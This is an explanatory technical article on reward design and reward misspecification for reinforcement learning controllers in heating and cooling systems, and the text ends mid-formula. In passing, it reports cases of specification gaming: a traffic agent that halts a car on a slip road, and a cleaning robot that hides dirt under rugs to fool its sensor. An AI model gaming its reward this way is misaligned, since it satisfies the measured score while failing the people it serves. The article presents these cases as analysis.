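# Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning controllers for real buildings

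## How buildings are heated and cooled, and what a learning controller is rewarded for

Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* that heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) causes about 15% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and costs on the order of $1 trillion a year in energy. Thermostats, timetables and simple rules control most HVAC equipment. Since the early 2000s, researchers have also tried reinforcement learning, a method in which software takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and learns to maximise its total reward over time.

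The reward is a number that must represent what owners and occupants want, which is broadly comfort, low cost and equipment that lasts. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward and what they want. Engineers disagree about how to avoid it. Some write a single reward that weighs comfort against energy and tune the weights. Others take comfort and equipment limits out of the reward and impose them separately, and a third group would let the occupants define comfort.

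### From a warm room to the chiller

One example is a two-storey office building in Mountain View, California, with about 8,700 m² of floor. Researchers have a simulator of it, called sbsim, that is calibrated to the real building. Li and Zhang (2026) describe the building's layout in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*. It has 126 zones, each a room or group of rooms whose temperature is controlled together. A terminal box regulates the air entering each zone, and one air handler and one boiler serve all the zones.

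Suppose the sun warms a corner office to 25 °C on a hot afternoon. A sensor in the zone sends the reading to the terminal box's controller and to the building management system, the software that reads the sensors and sends commands to the equipment. The box opens its damper to let in more cool air. As dampers open across the floor, the pressure in the supply duct falls, and the fan speeds up to restore it.

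The air handler at the other end of the duct mixes outdoor air with air returning from the rooms. With 20% outdoor air at 30 °C and return air at 24 °C, the mix is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 24 = 25.2 °C. This air then passes over a coil of cold water. When a valve admits more water to the coil, the chiller, which cools the water, draws more electricity. The chilled-water side follows the general plant described in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026). In winter, the simulated office's boiler and a hot coil heat the air instead.

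The temperature T of a zone follows from a heat balance. In its simplest form, which Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give, it reads:

C × (rate of change of T) = (T_outdoor − T) / R + Q_HVAC + Q_internal + Q_solar

C is the zone's capacity to store heat, and R is the resistance of its walls and windows to heat flow. The Q terms are heat from the heating and cooling equipment, from people and devices, and from the sun. A controller commands only the equipment, so a sunny room can still get hotter when the heating is off. In a heavy building, where C is large, the effect of a command may take hours to appear.

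### Rules, plans and layers of control

This equipment has layers of control. In the bottom layer, each loop holds one quantity at a target value, called its setpoint. Most loops move a valve or damper in proportion to the current error and to the error accumulated so far. Supervisory control chooses the setpoints for these loops. Direct control replaces the loops and commands valves, fans or compressors itself. Of the 206 field tests that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed, 148 used supervisory control and 58 used direct control.

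The layer a learning controller acts on limits how much harm a bad reward can do. In the Mountain View simulator, the controller can choose only two setpoints, both with fixed lower bounds, so it cannot switch the plant off. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel controller that acts directly on the equipment, setting a chilled-water valve between 0 and 100% every five minutes. A safety layer that the learning process cannot alter limits each move to ten percentage points, but the controller could still close the valve in a few steps.

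The usual baseline is a rule-based controller, which follows fixed schedules and if-then rules. The schedule for the Mountain View office heats the supply water to 77 °C between 06:00 and 19:00 and to 42 °C otherwise. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues quote a ventilation rule that opens a damper to 45% when carbon dioxide is at or below 750 parts per million, to 70% above 750 and up to 900, and fully above 900. The engineer who sets such rules has an objective in mind but doesn't have to write it down.

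Model predictive control (MPC) needs an explicit objective. It uses a model of the building to plan ahead, carries out the first step of the plan, then takes new measurements and plans again. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, tested an MPC controller on a simulated house with a heat pump. Every 15 minutes, it planned the next 24 hours in 96 steps, using a model that tracked the temperatures of the zone air, the building's mass, the walls, the floor and the heat pump's condenser. The model reproduced the zone temperature to within about 0.25 °C on data not used to fit it. MPC can only perform as well as its model and weather forecast allow, but the engineer can read the objective and the limits directly in the planning problem.

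### The same building as a learning problem

A reinforcement learning controller for the Mountain View office takes over the supervisory layer. Every five minutes it receives the *state*, 53 numbers that include readings from the air handler and boiler, the distribution of zone temperatures, and the time of day. It then chooses an *action*, the setpoints for the supply air (12 to 27 °C) and the hot water (37 to 82 °C). The simulator computes the next five minutes and returns a *reward* between −1 and 0, a weighted sum of lost comfort, energy cost and carbon emissions. Training changes the *policy*, which maps states to actions and is here a neural network.

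Training maximises the sum of future rewards, in which later rewards count for less:

r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is as much a part of the objective as the reward, but it is easy to overlook. Li and Zhang found that the simulator multiplied the learner's γ of 0.99 by a second factor of 0.9. This lowered the effective discount factor to 0.891 and shortened the effective planning horizon from 8.3 hours to 46 minutes, too short to prepare the building before people arrived. Correcting the error hardly changed the result on their mild summer day, when energy cost $37.41 instead of $37.18. When they also doubled the weight on comfort, the agent started to pre-heat, and the cost rose to $38.49.

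An untrained agent acts more or less at random, which could damage equipment and would annoy the occupants, so engineers first train it in a simulator. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) built a digital twin, or simulation, of an occupied house in Madrid. They trained agents on 200 simulated heating seasons, randomising the weather and the occupants' setpoints, then ran the best policy in the real house without further training. No real building could provide 200 winters of practice, but an agent trained this way learns about the house only through the twin, so its knowledge is limited by the twin's accuracy.

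### Measuring comfort

The simplest measure is a comfort band, a range of acceptable indoor temperatures. In the Mountain View simulator, the band runs from about 21 to 24 °C in occupied zones, and empty zones have no comfort loss at any temperature. Liebeskind and colleagues centre their band on 22.5 °C and vary how far it extends on either side, from 0.5 to 3 °C while the family is at home and from 3 to 10 °C otherwise.

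A comfort violation is time outside the comfort band. Some researchers report the share of hours in violation. Others multiply each hour by the distance from the band and add up the products, which gives degree-hours (also called kelvin-hours). Degree-hours account for the size of a violation, but they can give the same score to violations that feel different to people. A room 1 °C too cold for six hours and a room 6 °C too cold for one hour both score 6 degree-hours. Averaging over zones also hides how large a violation is in a single zone. In a seven-zone house like the one in Madrid, if one bedroom is 2 °C below its limit and the other six zones are fine, the mean violation is less than 0.3 °C.

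Thermal comfort depends on more than air temperature. The predicted mean vote (PMV), which the Danish engineer P. O. Fanger published in 1970, estimates the average rating a large group would give a room on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). It is calculated from air temperature, radiation from surrounding surfaces, humidity, air speed, and the occupants' clothing and activity. A companion index converts the PMV into the percentage of people likely to be dissatisfied, which is about 5% at a PMV of 0 and about 10% at ±0.5. ASHRAE Standard 55, the American standard for indoor thermal conditions, uses PMV in its main method for mechanically conditioned buildings and accepts values between −0.5 and +0.5.

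Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues summarise the standard as 20 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer. These figures are simplified, since the temperature that satisfies PMV depends on clothing, humidity and the other inputs. The standard also contains an adaptive model for naturally ventilated spaces where occupants can open windows and change clothes. Its neutral temperature is 0.31 times the recent average outdoor temperature plus 17.8, which gives 22.5 °C when that average is 15 °C and 25.6 °C when it is 25 °C.

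PMV reflects what occupants feel more closely than a temperature band does, but it requires more estimated inputs. Few buildings measure radiant temperature, and none track what every occupant is wearing. The hotel system that Ali and colleagues built computes PMV using a linear model to estimate radiant temperature. A reward based on PMV can therefore be wrong because its inputs are wrong, even where the index itself suits the occupants.

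### Misspecified rewards and hacked rewards

*Expectation Alignment* (2024) treats a reward as misspecified when the policy an agent derives from it fails to meet the user's expectations. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) distinguish three kinds of misspecification, each with an HVAC counterpart. In misweighting, the reward includes the right things in the wrong proportions, such as giving comfort too little weight. In ontological misspecification, the reward uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as air temperature for thermal sensation. In scope misspecification, the reward covers too small a domain, such as only occupied hours or only the rooms that have sensors.

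Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is behaviour that raises the written reward while making the intended outcome worse. A policy can do this by exploiting a fault in the reward, called misspecification, but such a fault does not always lead to hacking. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards, none of them for a building, and the true objective suffered in five. In one of the five, a traffic control task, the reward was for maximising average speed instead of minimising travel time. A large enough model permanently stopped a car on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down.

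Formal definitions of reward hacking differ. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true one. They prove that, across all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Practically every HVAC reward is hackable by that standard, so it does not help anyone judge a particular controller. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as what happens when a policy trained on the stand-in does worse on the true reward than some base policy. For a building, the natural base policy is the rule-based controller already in place. A learning controller is then a candidate for hacking if it leaves the occupants and owner worse off than the old controller did, but not if it only saves less than it might have.

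*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, also distinguishes gaming the training signal from breaking the intended constraints of the training environment. Exploiting a bug in an HVAC simulator would be an example of the second.

### Three causes that look alike

When an office is too cold at nine in the morning, the temperature alone is not enough to identify the cause. The reward may be wrong, training may have failed to find a good policy for a sound reward, or the policy may be good for a building that differs from the real one.

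Ali and colleagues give a clear example of a wrong reward. Their formula allows a bonus when a unit uses less energy than a target, but they set it to zero because they reasoned that a closed valve would earn the bonus even as comfort fell sharply. No hotel guests experienced this, since the controller has so far run only in shadow mode, in which the software logs its commands and nobody executes them.

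Incomplete learning can look like reward hacking. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) demonstrates this on a 25-square teaching grid, where the agent should walk to a goal worth +10 and avoid two pits. When Jueng changed the reward for a pit from −10 to +5, the agent ended in a pit in all ten training runs. The best policy under the written reward still went to the goal, which was worth 6.38 from the start after discounting, compared with about 4.0 for a pit. But the pit was nearer and ended the episode, so the agent rarely got far enough to learn about the goal. Jueng reports first mistaking this result for reward hacking. The pit became the best choice only when its reward exceeded 7.774. At +20, the agent again ended in a pit in all ten runs, this time correctly under the written reward.

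Comparing the learned policy with the best policy under the written reward distinguishes the two. A computer can calculate that best policy exactly on a grid, but usually not for a building. A weaker check for a building is to look for any policy that scores higher on the same reward. If one exists, training fell short, though other things may be wrong too.

Li and Zhang in effect did this for the Mountain View office. Their trained agent cost $37.18 a day. A fixed policy that held both setpoints at their minimum cost $35.51, emitted less carbon and, like the agent, caused no comfort violations, so it scored better on the written reward. The problem was the training data. Before training, the standard procedure loaded the agent's memory with 1,440 examples from the old schedule, which ran the water up to 40 °C hotter than necessary. Starting with an empty memory cut the cost to $35.57, closing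 96% of the gap. Changes to the reward weights, the horizon and the inputs had almost no effect on the gap. An engineer who saw only the wasted energy might well have spent weeks adjusting those weights. The result comes from a simulation of a single mild July day, when the building needed almost no heating, and Li and Zhang expect the effect to shrink in winter.

The third cause is a wrong model of the building. For the first version of their hotel controller, Ali and colleagues built a simulator that predicted what would happen by looking up what had followed similar situations in past records. In those records, valves were often open when rooms were hot, because the existing controller opened the valve whenever a room got hot. For some units, the simulator reproduced this correlation but not the cooling effect of opening the valve. For 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use fell as the valve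 opened wider. Even a perfect learner with a correct reward would have learned the wrong behavior from these simulations.

A subtler gap between model and building appeared in the Madrid house, where the trained agent ran from 24 March to 5 April 2026. Rooms repeatedly approached or passed their upper temperature limit while their heating valves were fully closed. Manjavacas and colleagues attribute this mainly to spring sunshine, which the digital twin had reproduced poorly. Five of the seven authors work for Georg Fischer, a building-equipment company, so they have some interest in clearing the controller, but the closed valves support their explanation because the controller had no further way to cool the rooms at those moments. The valve positions don't show whether a policy trained on a better twin would have stopped heating earlier in the day.

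The causes can also occur together. In the hotel project, the comfort penalty reached its maximum at an error of 2 °C, so larger errors did not increase it. In one simulated run, 11 to 51% of the steps were beyond that point, where the learner could not tell from the reward which way was better. This flaw in the reward shows up as a failure to learn, and the simulator was also unreliable.

### How much field evidence there is

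Most of what researchers know about these controllers comes from simulation. Khabbazi and colleagues found 2,892 papers on MPC or reinforcement learning for HVAC, of which 104 (4%) reported a field trial, a test on real equipment in a physical building. These trials took place in laboratories as well as occupied buildings.

| Field record to mid-2025 | Papers | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| MPC, residential | 21 | 49 |
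| MPC, commercial | 69 | 134 |
| Reinforcement learning, residential | 3 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning, commercial | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 104 | 206 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for 14 papers and 23 tests. The review's opening figure shows 16 such papers because two of the 104 tested both methods, and the demographic counts list each paper only once. The first commercial test dates from 2006 and the next from 2016. The three residential tests lasted three, five and five days, which together equal the 13 days in Madrid. The review excludes white papers and technical reports, so it omits unpublished commercial deployments. Many of the savings figures it collects are based on weak comparisons.

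In all of the reinforcement learning field papers, researchers trained the agent offline in a simulator before connecting it to equipment. The simulator was most often a neural network; others used the building-physics program EnergyPlus or simple heat-balance models like the one above. When one of these controllers misbehaves in a real building, the cause could therefore always be a faulty simulator, so the misbehaviour alone is not enough evidence that the reward is at fault.

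## The case for one reward that weighs comfort against energy

Anyone who pays a heating bill already trades comfort for money. A landlord who keeps an office at 20 °C when the tenants would like 22 °C has decided that two more degrees cost too much, and a family that lets the house cool overnight makes a similar choice. The thermostat setting does not show what a degree was worth to the person who chose it. Engineers who favour a single weighted reward want that price written into the reward, so that the owner can see, dispute and change it.

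A weighted reward also still works when no action can meet the comfort limit, because it penalises a small violation less than a large one. Liebeskind and colleagues point out that a strict limit can be impossible to meet. Their simulated house has no cooling, so if a run starts with the house too warm, no action can correct that immediately, and the engineer has to define separately what should happen. In practice, standard reinforcement learning algorithms also maximise one number, so somebody has to combine comfort and energy at some point.

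Often nobody has deliberately chosen how much energy to trade for comfort, as this argument assumes. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which Eisuke Togashi found 68 different reward structures in 79 studies, with weights that the researchers had set by trial and error. Such a weight still determines the trade between comfort and energy, but the building's owner may not know what it is.

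### Sinergym's default reward

Sinergym is open-source software for training controllers on simulated buildings. Its documentation, Sinergym's *Rewards*, gives a default that many other HVAC rewards resemble:

r = −ω λ_P P − (1 − ω) λ_T D

P is the power the building draws, in watts, and D is the discomfort, in degrees outside the comfort band. Energy has weight ω and comfort has weight 1 − ω. The two λ constants convert watts and degrees into numbers without units, of similar size, so that they can be added. Both terms are zero or negative, so the best possible reward is 0.

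The documentation defines D as |T − T_up| + |T − T_low|, where T_up and T_low are the limits of the band. Taken literally, for a band of 20 to 23 °C, this formula gives 3 everywhere inside the band instead of zero, and grows by 2 for every degree outside. The constant 3 would not change the best policy, but the doubled slope would double the weight on comfort. The accompanying text describes D as the distance from the band, and the calculations below use that meaning.

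By default, Sinergym sets ω to 0.5, λ_P to 0.0001 per watt and λ_T to 1 per degree. This ω weights energy and comfort equally, but the λ constants make one degree of discomfort count as much as 10,000 watts, which is a large demand for a flat but a small one for a hospital. The documentation warns users to adjust both λ constants for each building.

Even the meaning of ω varies. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues, 2024) used Sinergym but applied ω to comfort and 1 − ω to power, so a weight of 0.8 favours comfort in that paper but energy in the software's documentation.

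### One room, priced in euros

A single room illustrates the effect of weighting comfort against energy. In steady weather with no sun, a room at a constant temperature might lose 200 W for every degree between indoors and outdoors. If a heat pump with an efficiency of 3 heats the room, each degree of warmth takes 200 / 3 ≈ 67 W of electricity. At €0.30 per kWh, that costs €0.02 an hour, so every degree-hour below the comfort band saves €0.02.

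With a linear penalty of λ euros per degree-hour, letting the room settle s degrees below the band changes the hourly cost by

λs − 0.02s = (λ − 0.02)s

If λ is above €0.02, the penalty for each degree of shortfall exceeds the energy saving, so the best policy holds the room exactly at the lower edge of the band. At any weight below €0.02, even €0.019, the best policy stops heating altogether. Engineers call €0.02 an exact-penalty threshold because above it a linear penalty gives the same result as a strict limit, wherever the limit can be met.

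The Sinergym default is equivalent to €3 per degree-hour at this electricity price, 150 times the threshold. An owner who wanted to save energy could raise ω from 0.5 to 0.99 without changing the best policy for this room. At around 0.993, the best policy would be to stop heating. For a much larger building, the best policy under the default weights would be to leave it cold if it lost more than 30 kW per degree and the reward used one average temperature.

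This switch is less abrupt in real buildings because the comfort band moves with occupancy, the heat pump's efficiency changes and the walls store heat. Liebeskind and colleagues found that not heating was optimal at the lowest weights in their simulated house, but that energy use then rose over a range of weights rather than at a single one.

### The shape of the penalty

Many designers avoid the linear penalty because of that switch, or because they think doubling a violation more than doubles the harm. The table shows the best steady policy for the same room under other penalty shapes, where s is the shortfall in degrees, and λ, p and b are amounts in euros per hour.

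| Penalty | Best policy for the example room |
|---|---|
| Linear: λs | Holds the band edge if λ > 0.02; stops heating if λ < 0.02 |
| Quadratic: λs² | Always settles 0.01/λ degrees below the edge |
| Exponential: λ(eˢ − 1) | Holds the edge if λ ≥ 0.02; otherwise settles ln(0.02/λ) degrees below it |
| Step: p whenever s > 0 | Holds the edge if p exceeds the saving from no heating at all; otherwise stops heating |
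| Gaussian plus trapezoid: a bonus of up to b near the middle of the band, and a linear penalty outside it | Usually settles near the middle; may stop heating in cold weather if the linear part is below 0.02 |

The quadratic result follows from setting the slope of λs² − 0.02s to zero, which gives a shortfall of s = 0.01/λ. The room sits half a degree below the band when λ is 0.02, and a tenth of a degree below when λ is 0.1. No weight removes the shortfall, because the squared penalty is almost flat near zero while the saving grows in proportion to the shortfall. The choice of comfort measure therefore matters a great deal. At λ = 0.1, the room is outside the band for 100% of the winter but accumulates only 2.4 degree-hours a day, which nobody would notice. An engineer can fix this by raising the band's lower edge in the reward by a tenth of a degree.

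The exponential shape, which Sinergym also offers, avoids both problems for a reasonable choice of λ. Its slope is nonzero at the edge of the comfort range, so the controller can keep the room at that temperature. If λ is too low, the controller still heats the room, and at λ = 0.01 the shortfall is about 0.7 °C. However, a single very cold hour can outweigh the rest of the training data, which makes learning less stable.

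A step penalty, which is a fixed charge whenever the room is outside the comfort band, fails in the worst weather. If the band's lower edge is 21 °C and heating costs €0.02 an hour per degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, turning off the heating saves €0.12 an hour when it is 15 °C outside and €0.32 when it is 5 °C. With a penalty of €0.20 an hour, the agent therefore keeps the room warm on the mild day but leaves it unheated on the cold one. The agent also gets no credit for a partial recovery, since the penalty is the same whether the room is 5 °C or 1 °C too cold.

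The Gaussian-plus-trapezoid shape comes from data-centre cooling, where operators want a steady temperature near a target. In a home or an office, it rewards precision that people may not value. Suppose the band runs from 21 to 24 °C and the bonus is a bell curve one degree wide and worth up to €0.10 an hour. The best policy keeps the room at about 22.3 °C, which costs €0.026 an hour more than keeping it at 21 °C. Far from the middle, the bell curve is flat, so only the linear penalty gives the controller a reason to heat. If that penalty is only €0.01 per degree-hour, turning the heating off is the better choice when it is colder than about 14 °C outside.

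Google's simulator of the Mountain View office uses an S-shaped comfort loss for each occupied zone (Goldfeder and Sipple, 2024, *Real-World Data and Calibrated Simulation Suite for Offline Training*). The loss starts small, because people tolerate slight deviations, and levels off at a maximum where the room has become intolerable. This may well describe how people feel, but for control it has the same weakness as the step, because the loss barely increases when a room already near the maximum gets colder. The hotel controller's capped penalty had a similar flat region.

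### One weight for many buildings

The price of a degree depends on the building, so a weight tuned for one building may be wrong for the next. Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, faced this problem with 6,000 simulated buildings, from single-family houses to medium-sized offices. Their reward is

r = −(1/τ_T) × average over zones of (T − T_target)² − (w_E/τ_E) × E

E is HVAC energy per square metre in each time step. τ_T is fixed at 1, on the grounds that a degree means the same everywhere. τ_E is the average energy that a conventional reactive controller uses per step in the same type of building and climate. An agent that uses as much energy as that controller therefore loses w_E per step, whatever the size of the building.

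Taboga and colleagues describe w_E as the temperature deviation, in degrees, that is worth one unit of energy. The formula squares the deviation, however, so the unit is squared degrees. At the benchmark's standard value of 0.5, the conventional controller's total energy use weighs as much as a deviation of 0.7 °C in every zone. The formula also uses a single target temperature instead of a comfort band, so a room at 20.5 °C loses reward against a target of 21 °C even if the occupants are comfortable.

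Even after normalisation, the same weight had different effects in different buildings. At high values of w_E, the learned policy for the small office switched the equipment off, while temperatures in the medium office hardly changed. The reward may not be the only cause. At w_E = 5, the highest value tested, switching off lowers the energy penalty by 5 per step compared with the conventional controller. If that controller keeps the zones on target, switching off scores better only when the typical deviation stays below √5, or about 2.2 °C. An unheated office might stay within that limit in a mild climate but not in a Canadian winter, so a policy that switched off there would be a failure of training.

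In *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a conventional controller with a fixed setpoint runs through the same conditions as the agent at the start of each training episode, and the agent's reward is relative to that run. This makes rewards comparable between a cold week in a leaky house and a mild week in a well-sealed one. The designer must still choose the weights between cost and comfort.

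The cost of keeping a room one degree warmer varies with the weather, even within one building. If the example heat pump's efficiency drops from 3 to 2 in a cold spell, a degree-hour costs €0.03 instead of €0.02. With a fixed linear penalty of €0.025, the controller would keep the room within the comfort band in mild weather but let it fall below the band in the cold. Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues let the weights on comfort and energy vary with the outdoor temperature, which could correct for this. Changes in electricity prices have the same effect, but the owner may welcome a controller that lets the room cool during an expensive evening hour, as a price-conscious family might do by hand.

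### Rewards in money

The most literal version of this view, and one of the oldest, states everything in money. Manjavacas and colleagues trace the first use of reinforcement learning in building control to work Michael Mozer published in 1998. Mozer's Adaptive House, a Colorado home that learned from its residents during the 1990s, put a dollar price on discomfort, added the cost of energy and tried to minimise the total.

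Pricing discomfort in money makes the price easy to check. Goldfeder and Sipple cite research in which office workers performed best at about 21 to 22 °C and worse above 23 to 24 °C. Suppose that one degree outside the band reduces a worker's output by 1%, and that an hour of their time is worth €50. The lost work is then worth €0.50 an hour, 25 times what the example room saves. The 1% is only an illustration, but the conclusion would hold even if it were far too high. In an occupied office, a linear reward that uses realistic prices keeps the room in the band, and the exact weight hardly matters unless comfort is worth about as much as the energy, as in a bedroom at night or a draughty hall with two people in it.

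Google's reward has dollars in its records but not in the trade itself. Goldfeder and Sipple call it the 3C reward:

R = u C₁ + v C₂ + w C₃

C₁ is the average comfort loss over the zones. C₂ is the energy cost divided by the cost of running everything at full capacity, and C₃ is the same ratio for carbon. Each lies between −1 and 0. In an example record from the dataset, the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The record also sets the value of one person-hour at 300, apparently in dollars, but the comfort formula doesn't use it.

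The price that the weights imply can be calculated from the record. Energy for the five-minute step cost 2.3 cents, which was 0.9% of the maximum, so full capacity would have cost about $30 an hour. With weights of 0.5 for comfort and 0.2 for energy, the worst possible comfort throughout the building counts as much as 2.5 times that maximum, or about $76 an hour. Including carbon would lower this figure. At these weights, making every occupied room intolerable is about as bad as losing a quarter of an hour of one person's work. An owner who saw that number would probably want to change the weights, but nobody would spot the problem just by looking at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

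### Adding up the rooms

A building has many rooms but the reward is one number, so the designer has to combine the comfort measurements from each room. Most designers take a sum or an average.

Suppose a floor has ten rooms. Nine match the example, and the tenth is a corner room with two outside walls that loses 400 W per degree, so keeping it one degree warmer for an hour costs €0.04. The linear penalty is €0.03 per degree-hour in every room. It is 13 °C outside, the band starts at 21 °C, and little heat passes between rooms. The policy that maximizes the reward holds nine rooms at 21 °C and stops heating the corner room, which settles 8 °C below the band. This saves 8 × 0.04 = €0.32 an hour and incurs a penalty of 8 × 0.03 = €0.24, so the reward is €0.08 an hour better than if all ten rooms were warm. The average shortfall over the floor is only 0.8 °C.

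A supporter of weighted rewards can correctly reply that the controller did as instructed. The owner valued a degree-hour of comfort at €0.03, while providing it in the corner room cost €0.04, and a weight of €0.05 would have kept all ten rooms warm. But the owner receives the saving while somebody else sits in the cold corner room. Adding up comfort across rooms assumes that one person's warm office can make up for another's cold one.

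Other formulas divide the discomfort differently. With a quadratic penalty of λ = 0.05, nine rooms sit 0.2 °C below the band and the corner room sits 0.4 °C below. The corner room, which costs the most to heat, is still the coldest, but it stays close to the band. The designer could also penalise only the worst room on the floor. Keeping all ten rooms one degree colder saves 9 × 0.02 + 0.04 = €0.22 an hour, so the penalty on the worst room has to exceed €0.22 per degree-hour to keep the rooms within the band. The required penalty grows with each room added, so the designer must remember to raise it.

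### Reward shaping

Even a reward that weighs comfort and energy correctly can be hard to learn from. Goldfeder and Sipple give an example from their office simulator. Lowering the boiler's water temperature cuts gas use and so raises the reward in the next step. The rooms cool only many steps later, and the terminal boxes then call for more air, which uses more fan power. When cost and carbon had too much weight, a combined 0.6 or so and above, the agent could learn to take the early saving and end up using much more electricity.

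Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward to make learning faster or behaviour smoother. A common one in HVAC is an action-smoothness term, which penalizes every setpoint change so that the agent doesn't switch equipment back and forth. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* instead uses a term that penalizes excessive saturation, where an actuator stays at its limit.

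Such terms can change which policy is best. Suppose that without one, the best policy for the example room lowers the setpoint from 21 to 18 °C for ten hours each night. If the room cools and warms quickly, this saves 30 degree-hours, or €0.60. The setpoint moves six degrees in total, three down and three back up, so if the smoothness term subtracts more than €0.10 per degree of movement, the penalty exceeds the saving and the best policy keeps the empty room at 21 °C all night. Where switching wears out a compressor, the reward should include that wear at its actual cost, but a smoothness term added to make the graphs look tidy has no such justification.

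One kind of shaping is safe in this respect. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that a designer can add any term of the form

F = γ φ(s′) − φ(s)

without changing the best policy. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, states the result and uses it. Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one, γ is the discount factor, and φ, called the potential, is any function that scores states. The proof adds up the terms over time:

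[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

Each φ after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Over a long run, this leaves −φ(s₀), which depends only on the building's starting state. It changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

For a building, φ could be minus the room temperature's distance from the comfort band. The agent then gets credit as soon as a cold room starts to warm, and loses it if the room cools again. If the agent instead got a large enough bonus for every degree of warming, with no matching penalty for cooling, the best policy would be to let the room cool repeatedly and collect the bonus for rewarming it.

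Potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to change which policy is best under the written reward, even when that reward is wrong. Osei trained a simulated cleaning robot to optimize the reading of a cheap dirt sensor, and used shaping to help it learn. The robot covered two patches of dirt with rugs, so the sensor read clean, and never delivered any dirt to the bin.

HVAC researchers also use the word "shaping" more loosely. In *PIRS*, Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026) use "physics-informed reward shaping" to mean a weighted reward whose comfort term is based on the predicted mean vote. Changing the comfort measure would normally change the objective, but here it could not, because their simulator of five houses did not provide indoor temperatures. They instead calculated the predicted mean vote from the outdoor temperature, which no controller can alter, so the comfort term adds the same amount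 whatever the agent does and leaves the best policy unchanged. They report that energy cost was 15% above the rule-based controller's, compared with 11% for a similar reward with an ordinary temperature penalty. Neither figure is evidence for or against using the predicted mean vote in a reward.

### Rewards written by language models

Some researchers now ask a language model to write the reward. The model receives a description of the equipment, the sensors and the goal, and returns a formula or code. An engineer trains an agent with this reward, reports the results to the model and asks for a better version. This is attractive for buildings because each one needs its own constants, and few owners can pay an expert to find them.

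There is little evidence yet on how well rewards written by language models work for HVAC. Zaregarizi and Yavari warn that such rewards carry no guarantee of meeting comfort standards and write in their introduction that they demonstrate this empirically. But they tested no rewards written by a language model; the weaker ones they tested were simple formulas they had written themselves. Much of the recent work uses language models for other jobs. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) lists studies that use them to schedule equipment, explain a controller's decisions in plain language and automate control design.

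A language model could plausibly do better than trial and error at the routine part, such as flagging that 0.0001 per watt is wrong for a hospital. But somebody still has to supply the value that a particular owner places on a degree of comfort. Repeatedly improving the reward also requires a score to compare versions, and if that score is itself a weighted sum of energy and discomfort, the engineer still has to choose its weights. Whoever wrote the reward, the engineer can check it quickly with the arithmetic used for the example room. The engineer calculates the energy penalty for one degree of heating in the building's hardest room to heat, in the coldest weather, and compares it with the discomfort penalty for the same degree.

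## The case for comfort and equipment limits as constraints

A lecture hall needs a certain flow of outdoor air for its occupants, and the owner may not halve it to save money. A chiller needs enough water flowing through it, because slow-moving water can freeze and burst the tubes. Few owners could put a price on five minutes of low flow, and many would reject the question. Engineers who favour constraints take such requirements out of the reward and make each one a limit that the controller must not break, even if breaking it would increase the reward. The reward then covers only what the owner is willing to trade, usually energy or money.

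In *Energy-Efficient Control of a Building HVAC System using Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Devraj and colleagues describe why comfort limits are hard to impose on a model-free learning agent. An HVAC controller's main job is to keep temperature and humidity within limits, and saving energy comes second. MPC can accept such limits directly because it has a model that predicts the temperature. A model-free agent only chooses actions, so the engineer can forbid an action, but a temperature limit can only be "indirectly encouraged" through the reward.

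The simulated auditorium used by Raman and colleagues, modelled on one at the University of Florida, has both kinds of limit. While the room was within its temperature and humidity limits, the agent's penalty at each time step was the energy it used. The first step outside the limits carried a penalty of 15 and every further step 20, regardless of energy. After training on three months of summer weather, the agent almost always kept the room within limits in mild and cold weather, but it failed in a very cold spell, when the outdoor air was colder and drier than any in the training data. Raman and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar weather caused the failure, which is plausible because an agent learns to avoid a penalty only in conditions like those it has met.

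ASHRAE Standard 62.1, the American ventilation standard, requires a minimum flow of outdoor air per person and per square metre. For 175 people and 465 m², the minimum is about 0.92 kg/s. If half the supply air comes from outdoors, the fan must move at least 1.85 kg/s. The agent could choose only airflows above this minimum, so it could not save energy by supplying too little fresh air, whatever the weather.

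A bound like this sits outside the learned policy, needs no model of the building and holds from the first step of training. It works only if the fan and damper deliver what the controller commands and the number of people in the room is known. The auditorium had no way to count people, so the researchers assumed full occupancy during all scheduled hours.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

A simple bound works for airflow because the controller sets the airflow. Room temperature also depends on the weather and the occupants, so limiting it takes more machinery. One approach keeps the penalty from the weighted reward but lets the training process find its size. Liebeskind and colleagues set out the problem as

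maximise J_r subject to J_c ≤ d

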